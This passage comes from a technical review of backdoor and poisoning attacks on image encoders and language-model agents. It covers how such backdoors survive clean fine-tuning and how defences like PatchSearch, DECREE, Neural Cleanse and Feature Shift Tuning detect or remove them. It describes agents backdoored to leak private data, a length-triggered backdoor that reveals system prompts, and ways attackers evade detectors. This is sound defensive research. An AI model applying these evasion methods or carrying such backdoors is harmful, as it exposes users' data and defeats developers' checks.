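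| Attack | Success in the released model | Success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.05% |
| Finetuning-Activated Backdoor | 97.25% | 22.40% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 6.96% | 12.30% |
| Latent backdoor | 1.27% | 2.26% |

Backdoors that were strong before fine-tuning evidently did not always stay strong afterwards. The comparison is less useful for ranking the attacks, because Jin and colleagues ran the rival attacks outside the conditions they were designed for. The latent backdoor, for instance, requires frozen layers.

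The rise from 0.01% to 87.05% occurred as fine-tuning restored both the backdoor and the encoder's ordinary skill. The encoder had scored 92.21% on the aerial photographs before the attacker hid the backdoor, but the released version scored only 2.09%, about what guessing among 45 classes would give. The joint recovery fits Jin and colleagues' explanation that learning the skill and the backdoor together places them in the same features, so fine-tuning cannot easily recover one and erase the other.

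They found some support for this by releasing encoders at different stages of training. Encoders with higher accuracy on the target task kept more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). But that leaves most of the variation unexplained, and for Hibernated Backdoor the correlation was negative. The trigger mattered too. Simpler triggers worked well in the poisoned encoder, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect.

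### Dependence on the target task

In the aerial test, the attacker's pictures and the developer's came from the same collection, though no picture was in both. Jin and colleagues also ran tests with less similar data, for which they report a "flip rate" that counts only pictures from other classes that the trigger moves into the attacker's class.

The usual success rate includes images that already belong to the attacker's class, so with two equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would score about 50%. On hospital images classified by whether they show a tumour, the latent backdoor had a success rate of 57.02% but a flip rate of only 1.89%. Poison-then-Hide had a success rate of 91.94% and a flip rate of 71.81%.

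| Attacker's data | Developer's data | Encoder | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs (RESISC) | Different aerial photographs (UC Merced) | ResNet-50 | 87.46% |
| Aerial photographs (RESISC) | Different aerial photographs (UC Merced) | CLIP | 48.91% |
| Aerial photographs (RESISC) | Different aerial photographs (UC Merced) | DINOv2 | 39.74% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-18 | 45.22% |
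| House numbers (SVHN) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet-18 | 0.04% |

The last row shows the attack's limits most clearly. Both datasets contain the same ten digits, and the developer's model classified the handwritten ones with 99.39% accuracy, but the backdoor no longer worked. Knowing the target classes was therefore not enough. An attacker preparing an encoder for the traffic-sign team would probably need photographs that look like the team's own, although the aerial results show that these do not have to come from the same collection.

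Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack transfers to unrelated tasks. They found that fine-tuning could erase the backdoor if the developer's data included most of the attacker's poisoned pictures with their labels corrected.

### What inspections missed

Yang and colleagues tried six published defences on their models, some to detect backdoors and others to remove them. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six poisoned models as clean. A third, MNTD, detected the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. One removal method suppressed the backdoor but left the model too inaccurate to use.

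These results are unsurprising for an unadapted model, since the trigger does almost nothing before adaptation. A developer could inspect the model again after adaptation, but this worked little better against Poison-then-Hide. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned models and did not include the attacker's class among its top five suspected classes. DECREE, which is designed for encoders, flagged none. CLIP-Inspector, a detector built for CLIP, flagged all five poisoned CLIP models it examined, so the attack can be detected.

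### Clean fine-tuning of backdoored language models

Two studies of language models test the same supply chain with a simpler attack. The attacker inserts a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, with no special objective to make it last. A second developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) backdoored agents that use software tools on behalf of customers or browse the web. When an agent read certain text, the backdoor made it send private information to an outside server. To create the compromised models, the researchers used high poisoning rates of 50% for the tool-using agents and 25% for the web agents.

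They then fine-tuned the tool-using agents on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples. Of these, 70 came from a new domain, airline bookings, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The attack's success rate stayed above 90%. For the web agents, which were fine-tuned on a clean version of the poisoned data, the rate stayed at 100%. It also stayed at 100% for tool-using agents fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights.

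Clean training may even have strengthened one backdoor. Before clean training, the smaller tool-using model, with 3 billion parameters, leaked data on only 54.63% of airline tasks, because its poison came from the retail domain. The test after clean training used fewer tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But an increase would match *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where the backdoor grew stronger during clean fine-tuning.

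Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor much more. The backdoor is triggered by the length of the input rather than particular words, and it makes the model reveal private instructions that a company has given it. They planted it with poisoned coding examples, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never been poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the remaining backdoor.

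| | Tool-using agents | Web agents | *MetaBackdoor* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Particular text | Particular text | Input length |
| Later clean task | Other tool use | Same web tasks | Sorting news |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 to 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Success afterwards | Above 90% | 100% | About 40% |

The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Multiplying it by the number of training steps gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights. For the tool-using agents, the largest clean run had about 310 steps at 0.000001, while planting the backdoor took roughly 600 steps at 0.00001. The clean run was therefore about a twentieth of the size by this measure, so it was a weak test of whether the backdoor persists. The learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the web agents kept their backdoor at learning rates at least ten times as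 high.

The triggers also differ in how often they appear in clean data. Ordinary examples would almost never contain the text that triggered the agents, so clean training had little chance to correct the response. But training on any clean news article long enough to meet the length condition teaches the model to respond normally to that trigger.

Wen and colleagues mixed such counterexamples with the poison. With 100 counterexamples, the attack's success rate fell to 78.12% for a backdoor that required one exact length, but only to 94.90% for one that responded to any length above a threshold. Training on counterexamples after the poison may weaken a backdoor more, because no poisoned examples remain to offset them.

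A third possible explanation is the change of task. An agent that continues to use tools keeps practising the kind of action its backdoor depends on, while a model that learns to answer with a news topic is practising something quite different from reciting its instructions. This would fit the earlier evidence that clean training removes a backdoor when the training teaches a conflicting response.

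Heavy poisoning may also have helped the agents' backdoors persist. A success rate near 100% doesn't measure how much more likely a model is to give the attacker's response than any other. In a model trained on 50% poisoned data, that gap may have been large enough to shrink considerably before the success rate fell. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

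Boisvert and colleagues ran one persistence test with less poison, using a tool-using model poisoned at 5%. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, the model's success at ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, and the trigger was absent throughout, so training never penalised the leak.

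## Tests of defences applied before adaptation

Adapting a model on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place, so a developer may do better to deal with poison before adaptation. Whoever trains the source model can remove suspicious data or train in a way that resists poison, while someone who downloads the weights can only inspect them. Giving each data source a single weight would miss poison spread thinly through all of them, so the cleaning methods below examine individual items.

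### Finding patches in unlabelled images

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, propose PatchSearch for collections that have no labels to check. It exploits the fact that a trigger patch covers only about 5% of a picture but strongly influences its features. The method has five steps:

1. Train an encoder on the whole collection, poison included, and sort the images into 1,000 clusters by their features.
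2. For a given image, find the square region that does most to place it in its cluster, using Grad-CAM, a standard technique for locating the pixels behind a model's output.
3. Paste that region onto 1,000 other images and count how many move to the first image's cluster. A trigger moves many of them, while a piece of ordinary picture moves few.
4. Score two images from each cluster, drop the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until none are left. This scores about 8,000 of 127,000 images.
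5. Train a small classifier to recognise the 20 highest-scoring regions, remove every image it flags, and train a new encoder on the rest.

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch against Saha and colleagues' patch attack on ImageNet-100, with 0.5% of the images poisoned. In a case closer to transfer learning, they added 700 poisoned food photographs to the pre-training set and then trained a probe to recognise types of food. The trigger caused 3,127 false positives among about 5,000 test pictures without a defence, and 32 with PatchSearch.

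PatchSearch works only if the first encoder has learned the backdoor well. The attack succeeded 14.2% of the time on a small network trained with MoCo v2, so the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to find the poison. The researchers cleaned the data with a larger, more vulnerable model and then trained the small network on the result. A defender should therefore search with a model that is easy to attack, even if the final model is different.

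Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, argue that Grad-CAM often picks the wrong region. Their method, PoisonCAM, keeps most of PatchSearch but changes the second step. It blacks out a square at 256 random positions, one at a time, and records how the image's features change. If a stop sign is grouped with speed limit signs only because of a sticker, covering the sticker moves it back to the group of stop signs.

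Each position scores 1 if the image changes cluster. Otherwise the score lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the distance from the cluster's centre. Each pixel is then given the average score of all the squares that cover it, and the region with the highest total is the suspected trigger. For 8,000 images this takes about two million passes through the network, equivalent to going through the dataset 16 times, compared with 200 times in training.

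The next table shows both groups' results on ImageNet-100 with 0.5% poison and the same type of encoder.

| Tested by | Defence | Attack success | Poison removed | Images removed | Poison among removed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tejankar and colleagues | None | 34.5% | – | – | – |
| Tejankar and colleagues | PatchSearch | 0.8% | 98.8% | 1,567 | 48.3% |
| Qian and colleagues | None | 38.8% | – | – | – |
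| Qian and colleagues | PatchSearch | 4.8% | 84.4% | 12,808 | 5.4% |
| Qian and colleagues | PoisonCAM | 0.7% | 98.7% | 1,571 | 49.3% |

PoisonCAM's results are almost identical to those that Tejankar and colleagues reported for PatchSearch. Its advantage therefore depends on Qian and colleagues' re-run of the official PatchSearch code, and it is unclear why the re-run's results differ from the published ones. Two of the ten attacked classes account for most of the 4.8% average attack success. The rate was 24.5% for "laptop" and 15.1% for "pirate ship", but averaged 1.0% for the other eight. With twice as much poison, the difference between the methods was smaller, with rates of 2.0% and 1.1%.

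Trainers have to run these searches without knowing whether their data is poisoned. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on clean data, it removed about 6,000 images, or 5% of the collection, with only a small loss of accuracy. Having to train the encoder twice is a bigger drawback. Qian and colleagues found that trainers can sometimes stop the first run early. After 60 of the 200 passes, the attack on "laptop" had reached 92% of its final strength, but the attack on "goose" had reached only 32%.

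Both groups tested visible patches of 50 by 50 pixels and searched with a slightly larger window. A defender who does not know the size of the patch can try several windows and keep the one whose scores vary most relative to their average. Searching with a window does not help against CTRL, because its faint pattern covers the whole picture and leaves no small region to cut out or cover up.

Saha and colleagues proposed using trusted images to train a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one, without searching for the trigger. Because the trusted images never contain the trigger, the new encoder has little opportunity to copy the response to it. Tejankar and colleagues compared defences at 1% poison. With trusted images equal to a quarter of the dataset, this defence cut false positives from 1,683 to 38, but also cut clean accuracy from 50.1% to 44.6%. With 5% trusted, accuracy was 32.1%.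 PatchSearch used no trusted images and left 50 false positives, with 49.4% accuracy.

### Checking labels against features

When the source data have labels, an attacker may plant a backdoor by mislabelling pictures that contain a trigger, such as a sticker. An encoder trained without labels can expose the mislabelling. It tends to place a stop sign with a sticker among other stop signs, because the picture mostly shows a stop sign, so a "speed limit" label on it differs from the labels of its neighbours.

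Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, remove every image whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 poisoned images out of 50,000, the filter removed 11% of the clean images and 96.8% of the poisoned ones, leaving 32 poisoned images. The trigger still worked 68.9% of the time on a classifier trained on the remaining data. In Saha and colleagues' attack on unlabelled data, 65 poisoned images had almost no effect, so the share of poison removed is a poor guide to how well a defence protects the model.

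The researchers therefore added a second step, in which they put an image back with a different label if its neighbours agreed strongly enough on that label. Many of the relabelled images contain the trigger but now carry their true class, so training on them helps the classifier learn to ignore the trigger. Attack success fell to 4.2%. Clean accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 94.2% without a defence.

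Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, train the encoder without labels, freeze it, and fit a classifier using all the labels. They keep labels only for the half of the images that the classifier fits best, then fine-tune the whole model, treating the other half as unlabelled. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned, this reduced the success rate of a visible-patch attack from 100% to 0.96%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.4%. When they trained the first encoder with labels instead, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, so the defence depends on training that encoder without labels.

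Huang and colleagues report that their method still works when 20% of the data are poisoned, but Wang and colleagues found that it failed almost completely against a faint pattern added to the images once enough images were poisoned. They suggest that repeated selection causes this, because a few poisoned images that pass as clean can teach the model the backdoor, and the model then accepts more poisoned images.

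### Poison aimed at self-supervision

Both methods rely on training without labels to produce a clean encoder, but Saha's patch attack and CTRL can corrupt the encoder during such training. A patched speed limit sign lies among other speed limit signs and has the correct label, so a search for disagreements does not flag it. Li and colleagues found that SCAN, a detector that looks for statistical differences between triggered and ordinary inputs, also fails because the features of triggered pictures overlap with those of the attacker's class.

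Huang and colleagues tested one attack with correct labels, and their defence reduced its success from 99.2% to 0.3%. But the trigger was a two-by-two-pixel square, which random cropping and colour changes easily damage. When Li and colleagues tested triggers on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a patch fixed in one corner succeeded 10.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a patch in random positions reached 33.2% and CTRL's repeating pattern reached 85.3%. Huang and colleagues' defence probably worked because cropping and colour changes destroyed the trigger, and it might have failed against a sturdier one.

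Huang and colleagues exclude attacks on self-supervised learning from their study, arguing that the attacker must control the training process as well as the data. This is true of BadEncoder but not of the attacks by Saha and colleagues or by Carlini and Terzis.

### Filters for text

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested whether filters can find poison that contains nothing visibly suspicious. They instructed a language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They discarded every answer with a detectable reference to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. When asked to name favourites, the fine-tuned models chose the target far more often than models trained on clean answers. This happened even when the fine-tuned model and the model that wrote the answers came from different companies.

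The researchers then gave the defender unrealistic advantages. They told a language model how the attack worked and which target it promoted, and asked it to flag poisoned examples. The model caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of them. A filter based on unusual word frequencies caught at most 5.4%. Without these advantages, the two kinds of filter had flagged 7.8% and 3.6% of a clean dataset, so these detection rates are no better than the false-alarm rates. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an older backdoor that relied on an odd string.

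Rewriting every answer with another model worked better. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after each defence, with random removal of 10% of the data as the control.

| Target | Random removal | Informed filter | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

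Rewriting at least halved the effect for three of the four targets, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It helped less with the full GPT-4.1, where the Reagan figure fell only from 80% to 60%. Each percentage is based on 50 questions, so differences of 10 points may be due to chance. The general conclusion still holds, since none of the 11 defences the team tried on the data reliably stopped the attack.

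The attack poisons instruction data, which are used in post-training, so it affects transfer learning when someone later adapts the resulting model. It also needs a lot of poison. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simpler backdoors. The danger therefore comes much more from someone who publishes a whole instruction dataset than from someone who adds a few pages to the web.

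Filtering a pre-training corpus is a different problem because the poison is rare. Suppose 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poison but also flags 1% of clean documents. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. Losing 1% of the text would probably do little harm, so automatic deletion is practical, but nobody could read a million documents to check for an attack.

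The filter would also have to catch most of the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents but not with 100, so a filter would need to catch at least 60% of the 250. If the attacker expected filtering and inserted 2,500 documents, the filter would need to catch 96%. Such a rate would be hard to reach if the poison were written as ordinary prose, like the stated rules in the agent experiments.

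### Training that resists poison

A trainer can also leave the poison in the data and make it harder for the encoder to learn. Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of one training picture onto another. It reduced the patch attack's success rate from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. In a test on one class, pasting black boxes or random noise gave almost no protection. The researchers think that pieces of real pictures force the encoder to consider the whole image rather than one small region. Using i-CutMix after PatchSearch reduced the attack's success rate to 0.4%, the rate at which a clean encoder makes the same error on ordinary pictures.

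Much of the poison aimed at models trained on images and captions depends on false captions. RoCLIP regularly matches each picture with the most similar caption from a random pool instead of its own, which weakens the link between a poisoned picture and its caption. SafeCLIP first trains on images and text separately. It then applies the usual matching loss only to pairs that seem to belong together, and continues to train on the images and captions of the other pairs separately. Neither method has an obvious way to stop poisoned pairs whose captions are true. Qian and colleagues cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that adding a loss comparing images with images and text with text can effectively mitigate backdoors in CLIP.

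None of these methods comes with a guarantee, but splitting the data and voting does. The trainer divides the source data into k parts, using a fixed rule that considers each item on its own, and trains a separate encoder on each part. The developer adapts every encoder to the same clean target data and lets the k classifiers vote. A poisoned item that an attacker adds can enter only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by g votes, r poisoned items cannot have changed the result as long as

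2r < g

The guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, because the poison does not change the vote on them.

Splitting the data leaves little for each encoder. Even if all the classifiers always agreed, resisting 5,000 poisoned photographs in a collection of one million would take more than 10,000 encoders, each trained on fewer than 100 photographs. Resisting 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 language models. If the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest run were divided among them, each model would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the one trained in that run. Training need not take more computation in total, but the models would be much weaker, and answering any question would mean running all of them. Voting is also hard to apply to free text, since two models rarely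 write the same reply.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for signs of a trigger in a classifier when the developer has only the finished model. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to any input. For example, making a model classify every road sign as a speed limit sign normally requires changing much of the image, but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor for that label. If the pattern for one label is unusually small compared with the others, the method reports a backdoor and gives that pattern as its reconstruction of the trigger.

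Huang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger and a small set of clean data to repair backdoored classifiers. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of a visible patch attack from 100% to 2.3%. It had almost no effect on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole picture and still succeeded 98.5% of the time.

Neural Cleanse needs a classifier, so the owner of an encoder must first train one on it. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers on an encoder with a backdoor aimed at the digit one. Neural Cleanse treats an anomaly score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. The classifier for house numbers scored 2.18, but those for traffic signs and everyday objects scored 1.49 and 1.23, because neither had a label for the digit one. A clean result for one task therefore does not show that the encoder is safe for another.

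Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to inspect the encoder directly. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives nearly the same features to every picture that contains the trigger. In one such encoder, the average cosine similarity between random pictures was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes a batch of different pictures look alike to the encoder:

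minimise the size of the pattern, subject to average similarity > 0.99

DECREE classifies the encoder as backdoored if the pattern's size is less than 10% of the largest possible. It needs no labels or knowledge of the target task. It can also use images from outside the pre-training data, and 50 were enough in one test.

DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. However, most of these backdoors were planted by altering the encoder directly, as in BadEncoder. Only 36 came from poisoned training data, including all three that DECREE missed. Feng and colleagues also included only strong backdoors, requiring a success rate of at least 99% for those planted directly.

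Feng and colleagues tried three further attacks that poison only unlabelled images. DECREE detected CorruptEncoder but missed CTRL and Saha's patch attack, whose smallest patterns measured about 23% of the maximum. They attribute the CTRL miss to a trigger that covers the whole picture, and the Saha miss to a backdoor that worked less than 10% of the time. An attacker who knows about DECREE can evade it by training the encoder to give triggered pictures less similar features. This reduced attack success from 99.7% to 69.9%, which still leaves the attacker with a usable backdoor. Dormant backdoors can also pass inspection.

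DECREE does not handle text triggers, so it offers little help with language models. Draganov and colleagues instead questioned their poisoned models and had another model judge the replies. The judge flagged a problem in every test of a model trained to favour Reagan, but also in 30% of the tests of a clean model. This method worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

### Access, cost and false alarms

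| Defence | Access needed | Main cost | False positives or loss of accuracy | Attacks outside its assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch and PoisonCAM | All the source images | A second training run | PatchSearch removed about 5% of a clean dataset | Triggers that cover the whole image |
| Comparing labels with neighbours | Labelled source data | Training an encoder without labels | Flagged 11% of clean images | Poison with correct labels |
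| Splitting and voting | Control of source training | Running many models for every answer | Each model sees little data | More poison than the lead in votes covers |
| Neural Cleanse | An adapted classifier and clean images | 5 to 10 minutes, plus about an hour to train a classifier | – | Warped images, classes absent from the task |
| DECREE | Encoder weights and a few images | 15 to 20 seconds | Flagged 2 of 111 clean encoders | CTRL, weak backdoors, text triggers |

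The times for the last two methods come from small encoders trained on CIFAR-10, but they still show how much faster it is to inspect an encoder than to clean its training data. If the traffic-sign team downloads an encoder, inspection may also be its only option, because the publisher may not release the million photographs. The publisher could clean the collection before training, but the team would have to trust that it had done so. If the team has the photographs and trains the encoder itself, it can combine i-CutMix with PatchSearch and then run DECREE on the trained encoder. An invisible trigger like CTRL's could still get past PatchSearch and DECREE.

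False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a website that hosts models scans 1,000 encoders, of which 10 are backdoored. At the measured rates, DECREE would flag nearly all of the 10, along with about 18 clean ones. The measured false-positive rate is based on only two wrongly flagged encoders, so the actual rate is uncertain and could be as high as 6%, which would mean about 60 false alarms. A flagged encoder therefore needs further testing, for example by trying the reconstructed trigger on ordinary pictures, before anyone accuses its publisher.

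## Tests of defences applied during adaptation

A developer who downloads a source model can try to remove a backdoor while adapting it. The traffic-sign team would have the model and 500 clean photographs of its own, but not the million pictures used to train the model. In most tests of this approach, the clean data come from the task on which the poisoned model was trained. The defender therefore repairs an existing classifier, which is easier than building one for a new task, as the team must.

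### What decides whether fine-tuning works

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of retraining a poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier on 1,000 clean images, equal to 2% of its training set. The table gives averages over four attacks, each tested with 0.5% and with 1% of the training set poisoned.

| Part trained on clean data | Classifier at the start | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
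|---|---|---|---|
| None | Poisoned | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Classifier only | Poisoned | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Whole model | Poisoned | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Whole model | Random | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Encoder only | Random, then frozen | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Retraining only the classifier did not weaken the backdoor. The last method worked best because training had to change the encoder's features to fit a classifier with arbitrary weights. The method in the fourth row is closest to ordinary transfer learning, since a developer with a new target task needs a new classifier anyway. With that method, the backdoor still worked about half the time, with success rates from 7% to 96% depending on the attack and the poisoning rate.

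Backdoors planted with more poison were easier to remove. When poison made up at least 10% of the training set, retraining only the classifier brought every attack's success rate below 5% and reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Min and colleagues plotted the features for one attack and found that at 10% poison, triggered images formed a separate group, which a classifier can learn to treat differently. At 1%, they were mixed in with ordinary images of the attacker's class. These results count against the idea, suggested by the heavily poisoned agents, that more poison makes a backdoor more persistent.

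The effect of the learning rate is less clear. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.03 helped slightly against one attack but lowered accuracy too much. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), fine-tuning on 5% of the training data with a starting rate of 0.1 cut the success rate of a visible patch attack from 100% to 17%. A similar attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time in Min and colleagues' tests, but the networks and the amounts of clean data also differed. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that their data augmentation helped. It shifted pictures and filled the gaps with black edges, which may have resembled the trigger and taught the model to ignore it.

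More clean data helps only if training can change the affected features. Saha and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in their tests, and extra labelled data made the attack more successful.

The evidence on the distance between source and target tasks comes from attack experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, in which backdoors weakened or failed on target data less similar to the source data. The target datasets also differed in other ways, so neither experiment isolates the effect of distance.

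### Pruning units that clean images do not use

As the linear account of persistence explained, a rectified unit that outputs zero on every clean image gets no gradient, so fine-tuning cannot change it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) proposes removing such units before fine-tuning:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove units one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by a set amount, such as 4 points.
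3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean inputs.

The researchers tested this on a face recogniser, a spoken-digit recogniser and the US traffic-sign detector from the BadNets work. Attack success collapsed only after they removed 68% to 82% of the units in the layer. Clean accuracy had barely changed by then, which shows that the networks had a lot of spare capacity. The next table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

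| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |

The traffic-sign attack counts any wrong answer as a success, which partly explains why the figure stayed high.

An attacker who expects pruning can first remove the units that stay inactive on clean inputs, train the backdoor into the remaining units, and then restore the inactive ones as decoys. Pruning alone then fails because it removes only the decoys. But the backdoor now depends on units that clean inputs activate, so fine-tuning can change them. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced attack success to 0% for face and spoken-digit recognition and to 36.6% for traffic-sign recognition.

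Fine-Pruning did less well in later tests. Li, Lyu and colleagues gave each defence 5% of the clean training data. Averaged over six attacks, the attack success rate was 67% after Fine-Pruning, compared with 37% after fine-tuning alone. They think their network had so few units in its last convolutional layer that the same units served both the backdoor and the ordinary task. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Fine-Pruning on a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, using 1% of the clean data. Fine-Pruning reduced the success rate of a patch attack to 0.0%, but an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image still worked 99.5% of the time.

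### Distilling attention maps

In Neural Attention Distillation, the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model on the clean images, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original poisoned model, the student, then trains on the same images and also learns to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

An attention map records where in an image a layer responds strongly. If F_c is the layer's output in channel c, the map is

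A = Σ_c |F_c|²

calculated separately at each position. Squaring gives more weight to strong responses, such as those a trigger may produce. Each map is scaled to length 1, and the student minimises

classification loss + β × Σ‖A_teacher − A_student‖

where the sum runs over three points in the network and β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher.

With 5% of the clean training data, the defence cut average attack success from 99.0% to 7.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy by about as much. With 20% of the data, average attack success was close to zero.

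The student can end up less vulnerable to an attack than its teacher. One attack still succeeded 71.8% of the time after fine-tuning alone, compared with 19.6% against the student trained with attention maps. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because Li, Lyu and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, found that attacks still succeeded at a non-negligible rate after neural attention distillation. Their version also matches the relations between different attention maps. Across six attacks, the largest improvement they report over the original method is a further 94.85% reduction in attack success.

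### Shifting features and sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Training the encoder against a random classifier removed most of the backdoor in Min and colleagues' first experiment but cost almost 3 points of accuracy. Their main method, Feature Shift Tuning, lets the classifier learn too, but pushes it away from the poisoned one. It gives the classifier random weights w and then trains the whole model to minimise

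classification loss + α(w · w_old)

where w_old is the poisoned classifier's weights. The second term is large when the new classifier points the same way as the old one. Without a limit, training could make this term as negative as it liked just by making w longer, so the method rescales w to the length of w_old after every step.

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning changes how each training step works. It looks for weights θ whose loss stays low even after a small change ε:

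minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε), for ‖ε‖ ≤ r

Each step first moves the weights a distance r in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. This can move a model out of a narrow minimum that ordinary fine-tuning would not leave. However, a unit that is inactive on every clean image still gets no gradient unless the temporary move activates it.

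The next table compares these methods at low poisoning rates, mostly between 0.5% and 5%. The clean data were 2% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 5% for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. Each cell gives average clean accuracy followed by average attack success.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% / 87.8% | 97.4% / 82.1% | 85.2% / 95.4% |
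| Fine-tuning with a new classifier | 93.4% / 43.9% | 97.3% / 67.0% | 80.4% / 1.9% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 92.1% / 22.1% | 96.2% / 22.7% | 81.3% / 58.5% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 93.1% / 0.5% | 96.2% / 0.4% | 79.7% / 0.2% |

The paper reports an average accuracy of 90.07% for sharpness-aware fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but its individual results average 92.07%. The method tested was a simplified version of the published one, so the original might do better.

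Feature Shift Tuning was the most consistent method and still worked with only 50 clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning with a new classifier removed backdoors nearly as well and had slightly higher accuracy. The models there were larger, pre-trained transformers and the clean set was also larger, so the experiment doesn't show which difference made the backdoors easier to remove.

The traffic-sign team might not be able to use Feature Shift Tuning, because the method needs the poisoned classifier's weights and an encoder downloaded on its own has no classifier. Even if the download includes a classifier, its classes may not match the team's.

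### When the target data may also be poisoned

All these methods need clean data. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who trusts neither the encoder nor the target dataset and has no other data. Either or both may be poisoned. If both are, the poison may come from one attacker using the same trigger in both or from two attackers working independently. The developer also lacks the memory to train a whole network, so ordinary adaptation means training a small classifier on a frozen encoder.

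They found that existing defences fail in this setting for three reasons:

- Methods that detect poisoned images expect them to stand apart in feature space. They do so when the whole network trains on them, but much less when the encoder is frozen. In one test the most sensitive detector found 72% of the poisoned images, and the remaining 350 or so still gave an attack success rate of 76%, down from 92%.
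- Some training methods assume that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary classes, and so treat the images with the lowest loss as poison. With a frozen encoder this assumption was unreliable. One method singled out 392 traffic-sign images, none of them poisoned, and cut accuracy from 77.5% to 46.7%.
- Methods that repair a finished model usually need clean data. The one exception prunes channels whose weights allow a large change in output, but these were not reliably the channels that the trigger affected.

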